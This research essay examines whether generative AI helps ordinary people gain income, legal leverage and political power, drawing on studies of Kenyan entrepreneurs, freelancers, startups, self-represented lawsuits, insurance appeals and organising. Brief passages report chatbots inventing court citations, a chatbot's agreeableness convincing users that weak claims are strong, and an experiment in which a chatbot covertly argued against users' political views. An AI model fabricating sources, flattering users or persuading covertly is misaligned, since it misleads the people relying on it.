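The best-known experiment on AI advice for small businesses used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including fast-food outlets and poultry farms. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80% had never used generative AI.

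A random half of the owners could ask an AI adviser on WhatsApp unlimited questions, and it answered each with three to five practical suggestions. The others got business training guides. Hardly anyone used the guides, which is common with remote training. Mehmood (2024) tested business lessons by text message in Kenya and found low engagement and no effect in the longer run.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final published version of the study, reports that the adviser lowered the performance of businesses that started below the median by nearly 10%. It may have raised the performance of those that started above the median by over 15%, although that figure is less certain.

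Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and advertise more. If a food stall sells a meal for 100 shillings and spends 80 on making it, cutting the price to 90 halves the profit on each meal, so the stall must sell twice as many meals to make the same profit. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their business, such as a way to get power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

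In narrower jobs, AI has tended to help weaker workers most. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. A support worker needs one good reply at a time, but the average Kenyan owner had to choose among nearly two dozen suggestions, and weaker owners lacked the judgement to choose well. A 2026 model would probably give better advice and could check the stall's accounts before recommending a price cut, but the owner would still need money to act on some of its suggestions.

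### Knowing where to use it

A later trial of 515 startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), found much larger gains among better-prepared founders. Every startup got leading AI models, credits to run them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A random half also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because every startup had access to AI, the trial tested the effect of knowing where to use it.

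The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high, with the largest gains in the top tenth of firms. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* notes that only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the beginning, so the gain may be small in dollars for most of them. One firm went from nothing to $40,000 and four customers during the ten-week programme.

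The same startups wanted 39.5% less outside capital than the others, and no more staff. This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that people will be able to start businesses without raising money, at least for the sort of company that gets into an international startup programme, more than half of which had already launched a product. The trial doesn't show how much of the extra revenue was taken from competitors. If every startup studied the same cases, some of the advantage would presumably disappear.

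### Faster work and the same pay

Most people work for an employer, so saving time with AI makes them richer only if their pay goes up. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied both time savings and pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked each worker's answers to official records of their earnings and hours.

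Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots, but the gap existed before ChatGPT came out. Two years after its release, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours worked, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. They found no gain even for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

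One likely reason is that 85% of users spend at least some of the saved time on other tasks for the same employer. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, or accept the same pay because chatbots make the job more pleasant. *AI and the Extended Workday*, a study of time diaries from 2004 to 2023, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, and that in competitive markets the gains went to consumers or firms.

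The Danish data are the best evidence here that a worker can save an hour a day without earning more. But they end in December 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, and pay often takes years to adjust.

Changing occupation was the only route that seemed to raise earnings. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That comparison overstates AI's effect, because people who change jobs often get a raise anyway. Some may also have taken up chatbots because they had just started unfamiliar work. The most common moves were into IT support and office work. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in licensed occupations such as teaching and accountancy, where newcomers still need a qualification even if a chatbot can explain the work.

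### When competitors have the same tools

Freelancers don't have to ask an employer for a raise, but they have to compete on price. Suppose a logo takes the tenant ten hours without AI and five with it, and designers in this market will work for $20 an hour.

| Who has the AI | Price per logo | Logos sold a month | Hours worked | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 | 10 | 100 | $2,000 |
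| Only the tenant | $190 | 20 | 100 | $3,800 |
| Every designer | $100 | 15 | 75 | $1,500 |
| Every designer and every client | $30 | 20 | 100 | $600 |

When only the tenant has AI, a small discount brings in twice as much work, and income nearly doubles. Once every designer has it, anyone charging $190 for five hours' work will lose customers to someone charging $180, and the price keeps falling until designers earn $20 an hour again and clients pay half as much per logo as they did before AI. In this example, the tenant's income falls below $2,000 because clients buy only 50% more logos, and they would have to buy twice as many to keep it level. In the last row, clients can make a passable logo themselves for $30 worth of time and effort, so few will pay a designer more than that.

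The price stops falling when a seller has something that rivals can't copy, such as a licence, a loyal clientele or a shop on a busy street. This is a real difficulty for the optimists. If everyone has the same assistant, lasting profits will tend to go to people who own something else that is scarce, and many of those people are already well off. (The tenant also gains as a customer when other people's prices fall, which is a separate question from income.)

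Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. One said there used to be an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then template websites and AI. Another said clients offered her less because they could do the job with AI too, so the threat alone was enough to lower the price. Only three of the thirty described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so the interviews show how AI can lower prices but not how often it does.

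An early study of Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Writers and others in occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Since earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, the average job seems to have paid about 3% less.

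Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. They trained a model to predict who got hired, using each freelancer's price, credentials, reputation and description of their own skills. After ChatGPT's release, everything except price became about 7.8% less important in the fields most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed fields, and price became 1.1% more important. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports that these changes had grown to 10.1% and 1.8% by the final year.

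This helps some people who start with less. In the most exposed fields, cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the study, and those with strong credentials had lost about a tenth of their hiring advantage. But overall demand in exposed fields fell by 7%, and the study counts contracts rather than earnings, so a beginner can gain on an expert while both earn less than the expert used to. The study also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, who may well have been among the worst hit.

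*AI's First Substitution*, a paper from Ramp Economics Lab, found that the share of American businesses' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI providers rose from zero to nearly 3%. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely. AI may not explain the whole fall, because part of it may have come before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

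### More companies, and smaller ones

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg predicts that there will be more companies, each with fewer people. American data so far mostly fit this prediction. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares industries where people use AI for many tasks with industries where they use it for few. After the release of tools like ChatGPT, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in the first group. New startups in that group also had about 25% fewer employees.

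A startup that would have begun with four people now begins with three, which is still far from an economy of one-person companies. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) mention Sam Altman's remark that his friends were betting on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear, but they found a more modest change in the 94,789 startups they studied. These startups were founded between 2018 and 2021, had 11 employees on average and had raised about $3 million. Those most exposed to AI cut their staff by 8% and became more likely to have high sales.

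The people who lost those jobs were mainly junior. About half of them took around six months longer to find new work, and many ended up in lower-paid jobs. Gupta and colleagues found that jobs at new startups roughly made up for the losses, but a larger share of the new jobs were senior. So AI can make it easier to found a company and also keep the tenant from getting a first job at one.

Capital seems to be less of an obstacle to starting a company than it was, though founders still need more than an AI assistant. Bena and colleagues found that new firms spread into regions with little venture capital (money invested in young companies in return for shares). Gupta and colleagues found that the investors most involved in markets exposed to AI made 7% more investments, while their first cheques were 12% smaller on average. Still, over half of the industries in Bena and colleagues' data had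 no measurable exposure to AI, and mining and delivery services had very little. An assistant can reduce the number of programmers a software founder needs to hire, but it can't replace physical equipment such as a haulage firm's lorries.

Founders also have to persuade lenders and customers to trust them. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, note that entrepreneurs use ChatGPT for loan applications, where a wrong price or an invented product could get the application rejected. They built a tool that links each claim in an AI-written business plan to what the entrepreneur had entered, and 14 people tried it at workshops in Maryland, discussing their plans in pairs and then as a group. The tool may well prevent such mistakes, but a well-prepared application doesn't give the borrower a credit history or collateral, and banks may rely on those even more if many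 applications are well prepared.

Reaching customers is difficult when a supplier could become a competitor. Bena and colleagues found that among startups with AI-based products, about 95% relied to a meaningful degree on other companies' models, and 44% relied on them heavily. A provider could raise its prices or launch the same product. Open-weight models give founders some protection against price increases, but not against a provider launching a competing product.

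The new founders don't look much like people without assets or connections either. Bena and colleagues found that they often came from occupations where AI is useful, and that they didn't appear to take a pay cut to start their companies. At companies built around AI, hires are more senior and more often from elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. Even if Zuckerberg is right that there will be many more small firms, the tenant could still have little chance of owning one that lasts.

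### From income to assets

Extra income gives people more bargaining power only if they can keep some of it. If the tenant earns another $100 a month by using AI and saves all of it, they will have $1,200 after a year, which is less than one month's rent of $1,500. The landlord's 12% increase would add $180 a month to the rent, more than the whole gain.

To show that AI help lets people without assets acquire them, a study would have to follow people who start with almost nothing, perhaps for five years, and measure their net worth, meaning savings, tools, shares and property minus debts. It would have to include people whose businesses failed. It should give assistants to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and to nobody in others, because if it gave them to individuals, a shopkeeper could appear to gain from AI just by taking customers from the shop next door. The result would favour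 the optimists if poor people's net worth grew faster in the towns with assistants, and more so if their share of local wealth rose. If incomes rose but net worth didn't, competition, rent or living costs had probably absorbed the gain.

Researchers can no longer keep a whole town away from AI, so they would have to compare a free chatbot with something better, such as a good assistant plus training or a small grant. The grant would be especially informative, because if people got much richer with an assistant and $1,000 than with either alone, that would show that a lack of capital had limited what they could earn with the assistant.

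Much of the evidence that supporters of AI coaching cite is weaker than this. Educate!, an organisation that runs business bootcamps for young people, reports that incomes rose 62% among participants who also got coaching and support on its AI platform. But that figure compares income before and after the bootcamp, so it includes the effects of the bootcamp itself and of anything else that changed in the meantime.

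Better trials have begun with people who have few assets. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson (2026) is giving half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala access to an AI mentor. J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a pilot in Pakistan of an assistant designed for people who can't read, with 200 women who run very small businesses. The pilot has only 50 women in each group, so it will probably miss anything but a large effect on profits. A World Bank trial, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, runs until July 2027 in Indonesia, where an estimated 93% of firms are unregistered.

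## Turning AI help into legal claims and political organisation

An AI assistant may help a tenant make a richer landlord give way, through a court case or a rent strike, even if it doesn't make the tenant any richer. Neither route requires the tenant to own much, but both depend on other people, such as a judge with time to hear the case or neighbours willing to risk eviction.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

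The American federal courts offer a partial test of Zuckerberg's idea of a lawyer for everyone, because people can sue there without a human lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of about 23,000 a year to over 41,000. The number of cases with lawyers barely changed.

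Almost all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was largest in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made complaints easier to write.

But AI may not be the whole explanation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings had been rising since 2021, that households were getting deeper into debt, and that federal agencies had cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left people to sue for themselves. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. The self-represented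 share rose by 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier trend. This fits the AI explanation, because most American prisoners can't use chatbots. It doesn't rule out the others, because credit card debt and weak consumer protection also matter more outside prison.

In random samples of 200 complaints a year, Shah and Levy found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. State courts handle nearly all American cases, and AI may be more common there. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. The exact share is very uncertain, because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

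### How their cases end

Shah and Levy also compared how self-represented cases ended before and after capable chatbots became available, counting only cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The sides settle | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side loses | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side wins | under 1% | under 1% |

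People without lawyers still almost never win outright, but many more of them now settle. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, or roughly 2,000 more a year. If many more hopeless cases were being filed, the settlement rate should have fallen, and it didn't. However, we don't know what these people got, and a settlement might be a cheque for $20,000 or an agreement to drop the case for almost nothing.

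In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found less encouraging results. He scored thousands of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints on features typical of AI prose, such as very even sentence lengths, and flagged the highest-scoring ones. Among complaints written without a court template, the flagged ones had about a third more legal citations per thousand words. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases did not win more often either, but only 47 of them had reached a clear judgment, so that comparison shows very little.

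A complaint in federal court must state facts that make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may be better at producing fluent legal prose than at drawing out what happened to the user. Easier drafting may also bring weaker cases into court, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may convince them that a hopeless claim is strong. The method for detecting AI text may also mainly identify people who paste in a chatbot's text without editing it, and they may be the least careful users. Better models should help with some of these problems, but not with a claim that has no legal basis.

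Cohen-Sasson found that flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared earlier in his data, which suggests that AI is bringing new people into court. The new plaintiffs aren't especially poor, though. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The $405 federal filing fee may be one reason, since AI help with writing a complaint doesn't reduce it.

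None of this shows what a superintelligent lawyer would do for people, because today's models aren't superintelligent. In an October 2026 test of multi-step legal work, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, according to Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes other legal AI tests. The largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while billing almost the same number of hours, so clients who could afford any AI on the market still chose to pay more per hour for human lawyers.

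### Invented cases and busy judges

Nicole Silverberg sued her former landlord in Las Vegas with help from ChatGPT and Grok. A judge criticised her for citing cases that didn't exist, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such invented citations. It listed 2,184 decisions in October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

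Well-funded opponents make the same mistake: lawyers defending the insurer State Farm against a former Los Angeles homeowner admitted that AI had invented cases in their filings, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). Judges seem to be fairly forgiving towards ordinary people. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases with false material, six of which involved people without lawyers, and no large fines for non-lawyers. A tenant who makes this mistake is more likely to lose the judge's trust in the rest of the filing than to receive a large fine.

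Invented citations should become rarer as models get better at checking their sources. The shortage of judges' time is a harder problem. Shah and Levy found that filings, orders and other recorded events in the first six months of self-represented cases had risen 158% per court by the second quarter of 2025. They had risen 38% per case, compared with 23% per case where people had lawyers. Both kinds of case are therefore producing more paperwork, and only Congress can add permanent federal judges. Cases weren't yet taking longer, but they probably will if this continues. Delay would help a tenant who is fighting eviction, because the tenant stays in the flat, but it would hurt one who is waiting for a repair.

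Cheap lawsuits can also give people leverage without a ruling. Suppose a company would have to spend $5,000 to fight a tenant's claim, and the tenant would accept $2,000 to settle. The company saves $3,000 by settling, even if it's sure it would win. But if AI cuts the cost of fighting to $500, the company will fight. It might also fight early claims that would be cheaper to settle, to discourage later ones.

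Companies have already started to respond to AI-assisted lawsuits. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports lawyers' complaints about a wave of suits against mortgage companies, full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess all such claims early and consistently to control costs. Doing so should help companies pay good claims quickly, but it should also make it harder for plaintiffs to get a settlement just because their suit is expensive to fight.

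### Tenants who never answer

Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a study of eviction cases in Los Angeles County. In 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a landlord can win simply because the tenant didn't respond.

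An assistant could do a lot of good here just by reading a photo of the notice, explaining the deadline and filling in the answer form. It wouldn't have to argue better than the landlord's lawyer. But tenants who are too overwhelmed to open the envelope won't use it, so the Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court are running a randomised trial of clearer notices with text-message reminders. They also plan to test an AI tool that helps court staff spot legal errors before the court enters a default judgment. That tool could protect tenants who have never used AI, because the court would run it for everyone.

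Landlords and debt collectors can use AI to file more cases, too. Georgetown Law says corporate filers in state courts are already using it, particularly in debt collection, where a few companies bring most of the predatory cases and aim to win by default. Suppose 100 eviction cases produce 33 default judgments. If AI halves the share of tenants who default but also lets landlords file twice as many cases, there will still be 33 default judgments.

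### From a judgment to a repair

A tenant who wins in court still has to get the judgment enforced. If the landlord ignores an order to pay $4,000, the tenant must usually go back to court for an order against the landlord's bank account or property, and a bank or an officer has to carry it out. An AI assistant can draft these requests. It is fairly easy to collect from a company that owns four thousand flats, because it can't hide the buildings, but much harder to collect from a builder who closes one company and opens another.

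Some claims never reach a judge, because a contract may send disputes to a private arbitrator and governments are immune from many kinds of lawsuit. A court that rules against a government still depends on officials to comply. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. AI help with legal claims is therefore most useful against opponents weaker than the state, in places where the state obeys its courts.

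### Insurance appeals

A good letter can also be worth a lot of money in a health insurance dispute. In a January 2026 poll, a third of insured American adults said that an insurer had refused in the past two years to cover care their doctor had prescribed, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers have automated part of the work of refusing claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, using a system that flagged claims for rejection, had denied over 300,000 of them in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

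Very few patients appeal when an insurer denies their claim. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* puts the share at 1%, but Claimable's own figures, under a million appeals for 850 million denials, imply a share closer to 0.1%. The company charges $50 for an AI-written appeal and says that about three-quarters of its users succeed. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* explains that Claimable limits the AI to selected medical studies, insurance law and earlier appeals to prevent it from inventing evidence, so the service covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

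The non-profit Counterforce Health writes such letters for free. One user, surnamed Reisen, needed a brand-name drug because the generic version left her too unwell to run her business. After her insurer turned her down twice, she sent an 11-page AI-written letter to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator and won her third appeal, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The regulator may have mattered as much as the letter, since an insurer has more reason to reconsider when its regulator is watching.

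The 75% success rate comes from the company and doesn't show how much the AI adds. People with strong cases are more likely to pay for an appeal, and some would have won with a letter they wrote themselves. But so few people appeal that getting more of them to do it could help many patients, even if the AI's letters are no better than a careful person's.

AI help with appeals would put little pressure on insurers at first. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims of $2,000 each, saving $2 million. If 1% of patients appeal and three-quarters of them win, the insurer pays about $15,000. If AI raises the appeal rate to 20% and half of those patients win, it pays $200,000 and keeps nine-tenths of the savings. The 100 patients who win are much better off, but the insurer has a strong reason to change its behaviour only if most patients appeal or a regulator punishes wrongful denials.

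### AI in campaigns and protests

One person can win a court case or a regulatory complaint alone, but political change usually takes many people, and activists and parties have used AI to find and inform supporters. In Kenya in 2024, developers built chatbots that explained an unpopular finance bill and listed politicians' scandals. Huge protests followed, in which police killed dozens of people, and President William Ruto withdrew the bill. The government brought back some of the tax measures later that year. The chatbots probably helped protesters understand the bill, but the street protests forced Ruto to withdraw it.

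The jailed Pakistani politician Imran Khan used an AI copy of his voice to address supporters in December 2023, getting around the state's control of who could speak to voters. Candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group in the election two months later, but his rivals formed the government and the state kept him in prison.

In 2016 a group of Walmart employees released an app that used IBM's Watson, an early AI system, to answer questions about company policy and employment rights. Walmart told its staff not to install the app.

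Opponents have the same tools. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant used phone calls imitating President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that elections tend to correct such imbalances, because if a tool gives one side an unfair advantage in one election, the other side will have it by the next. They also note that changing people's votes is very difficult. On that view, AI is more likely to change how campaigns work than who wins them. This is less reassuring when one side has much more money, as when a tenants' union faces an association of landlords.

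### What slow organising builds

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thinks that making protest easier can leave a movement weaker. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she compares the American civil rights movement with protests organised on social media. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and sound equipment for about a quarter of a million people. Many of them had already worked together for years. During the Montgomery bus boycott, for example, activists had kept a car pool running for more than a year. Through this tedious work, they learned to make decisions together and to trust one another. Politicians could also see that people who could organise such a march could probably organise boycotts and voters too.

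In 2013, protesters used social media to fill Istanbul's Gezi Park within days. But they had never needed to develop a way of making decisions together. When the government offered to negotiate, they had no agreed representatives, and after police cleared the park they struggled to settle on a new plan. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze, in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first brought it together, even after its opponents have learned to counter it.

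She distinguishes several capacities a movement needs: getting the public to listen to its account of the problem, disrupting business as usual, and threatening politicians' jobs or changing institutions. A crowd in a square used to be good evidence that a movement had all of them. Crowds are now easy to assemble, so they are weaker evidence, and a government can more safely wait for them to disperse.

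AI agents could do much of the tedious work of political organising, such as booking buses, keeping a strike fund's accounts and recording the group's decisions. They could also help members reach decisions by asking for everyone's opinion each evening and proposing a compromise by morning. This might fix a weakness that social media created, since crowds organised on Twitter had no minutes, no budget and no one to draft a counter-offer.

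Commitment is harder to supply. Suppose the landlord can afford to evict 50 households but not 400. Agents could collect conditional promises, as in Krier's coalitions, so that nobody takes a risk until 400 have agreed. But in the second month the landlord offers 30 of the households a discount to start paying again, and the others wonder who will give in next. An experienced union has someone on each staircase who can knock on doors that evening, whereas the 400 people in a strike that agents organised in an afternoon have never met.

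A joint account might reduce the tenants' need to trust one another. They could pay their rent into it, and it would release the money only when the landlord made the repairs or a majority voted to end the strike. Then nobody could secretly break the strike with that month's rent. But a court could freeze the account, and the tenants would still have to trust whoever ran it.

Lazar and Cuéllar value political participation partly because the effort it takes shows people's commitment, and because people learn from the experience. It also reduces the risk that intermediaries will weaken people's demands. An agent that attends every meeting for its user makes attendance a weaker sign of commitment, much as letters to a council mean less when they take no effort to write, and the user learns less. Lazar and Cuéllar also think that democracies need some delegation, so they don't conclude that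 people should do everything themselves. A sensible compromise might be for agents to handle the bookkeeping and urge their users to attend the meetings.

Researchers could test whether this works by giving 100 new tenants' associations an excellent AI organiser and another 100 a part-time human one, then following both groups through a real dispute. They would need to see whether each association could change its tactics after the landlord's first response and whether it still had active members a year later. Attendance at the first meeting would be much less informative. Switching off the AI for a month would show how much the members could do without it.

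### Who can use AI to persuade

Organisers also have to persuade people who don't yet agree with them, and AI has become very good at this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter most here because they turn AI help directly into money. A tenants' union that can't afford canvassers could use AI to fill a strike fund. But if every other cause does the same, donors will get many more requests and probably won't have much more to give.

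Covert persuasion seems far weaker. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The paper's title, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, is fair for a single user, but an effect of that size may be less reassuring across a whole electorate.

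An open conversation can persuade only people who agree to have one. If 1% of voters talk to a union's chatbot and each moves by 21 points, average opinion moves by about 0.2 points. To match a covert effort that moved every voter by 1 point, which is enough to decide a close election, the union would have to reach almost 5% of voters. A company whose assistant most people already use could reach all of those people without asking them. This comparison assumes that the effects last equally long and would be the same for people outside the experiment.

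A citizens' group can now cheaply rent the same persuasive AI model as a large company, but it still has to find people willing to talk, through members, volunteers or paid advertising. A rich campaign can buy more advertising, and a popular AI provider doesn't need any. Members who already know their neighbours therefore still give the group an advantage that the landlord lacks.

Persuading people does not guarantee that they will act. A person who comes to support rent control after talking to a chatbot may answer a survey differently but still not vote, give money or withhold rent.

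### Whether the gains will last

The most solid gains so far are the extra settlements and the treatment patients get after their insurer had refused it. Both come from people using existing procedures that most had found too difficult or discouraging. Institutions designed those procedures, or at least budgeted for them, expecting few people to use them. They can respond to the increased use by approving more claims in the first place, which would be the best result for citizens. They can also automate their replies, ask for more documents, charge fees or lobby for stricter rules.

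The success rate of insurance appeals could therefore be misleading. If an insurer responds to AI appeals by initially denying twice as many claims, more appeals may succeed while fewer patients get treated. A better test would be to offer free AI appeals to everyone in some randomly chosen counties and track, for at least three years, what share of prescribed care patients there receive. Researchers should also record how long patients wait and how premiums change, because insurers may pass the cost on to everyone.

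For lawsuits, researchers need to know how much money people receive after costs, including people whose cases fail. The most informative comparison would be between companies that have started using AI to assess and answer AI-written claims and similar companies that haven't. If tenants and borrowers keep receiving similar amounts from both, they probably had good claims that companies could previously ignore. If payments fall sharply once a company automates its replies, the company had mostly been paying because it was expensive to have a lawyer answer the claims.

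## Who has gained from generative AI so far

The plaintiffs who settled and the patients who won appeals are a tiny fraction of the people who use generative AI (systems like ChatGPT that produce text, images and code). Economists have tried to measure what the other users have gained, but many of their measures are of little use for understanding power.

A tenant who would want $124 a month to give up their AI assistant gets a real benefit from it, but can't use that benefit to pay the rent or build up a strike fund. Higher wages would help with both. A worker who can easily find another job can also more safely refuse demands. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, shows how workers are doing relative to owners of capital, though it includes chief executives' salaries. A company can spend its profits on lawyers, lobbyists or more computing power, and if it owns data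 centres it already has some material power. These measures show which groups are gaining things that would help them in a dispute, but not who actually wins one.

### What users get

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. To estimate it for generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They offered each person one amount of money to give up all AI tools for a month, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve up to $500 is the average value of a month's access.

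That average was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying it by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Collis had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024. Nguyen updates the estimate on a web page, *What is generative AI worth?*, and puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

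The typical user values AI much less than the average suggests. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for $11.48 or less. If everyone had valued it at this median, the surplus would have been about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Most of the total therefore comes from a minority who value AI very highly, mainly people who use it a lot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and that a college degree made no clear difference. This supports the optimists' case, since a benefit that went mostly to the well-off would do little to narrow any gap.

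The dollar figure could be too low or too high. About 12% of people refused even $500, and if each of them would have held out for $1,000, the total would be about $83 billion higher. But the question was hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would take in real life. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A tenant with $30 left at the end of the month can refuse $124 to give up the assistant without being able to pay that much for it. It was reasonable to ask what people would accept, because users already have these tools, but a citizen's bargaining power depends more on what they can pay.

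The survey asks what each person would accept to give up AI for a month while everyone else keeps it, which is a bigger problem for the question of power. A tenant whose landlord uses AI might want $200 to go without it, even if they would be just as happy with neither of them having it. Almost half of the people surveyed use AI for work, and some of them probably need it to keep up with colleagues. So part of the surplus may be compensation for falling behind, which isn't a gain over a world without AI. Researchers could estimate that part by also asking what people would accept if their colleagues, competitors and landlords gave up AI for the same month.

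Collis calculated that consumers got about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024, by comparing his estimate of $97 billion in consumer gains with about $7 billion of American revenue. The 2026 estimate uses a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion in 2025. This comparison is fair for chatbots that people use at home, but it leaves out what businesses pay for AI and what chipmakers earn, both of which have since become very large.

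### Workers' jobs and pay

Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI use had no measurable effect on the average Danish worker's pay up to December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't hire, dismiss or pay people any differently from other workplaces, even when they also bought special tools and trained their staff. But employers did affect who could benefit. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work where the employer did nothing to promote them. Where the employer provided encouragement, tools and training, 93% had, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

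American data are more recent and less reassuring for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records up to June 2026 from a group of firms together employing 3.5 to 5 million people. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

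Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay didn't adjust in the same way.

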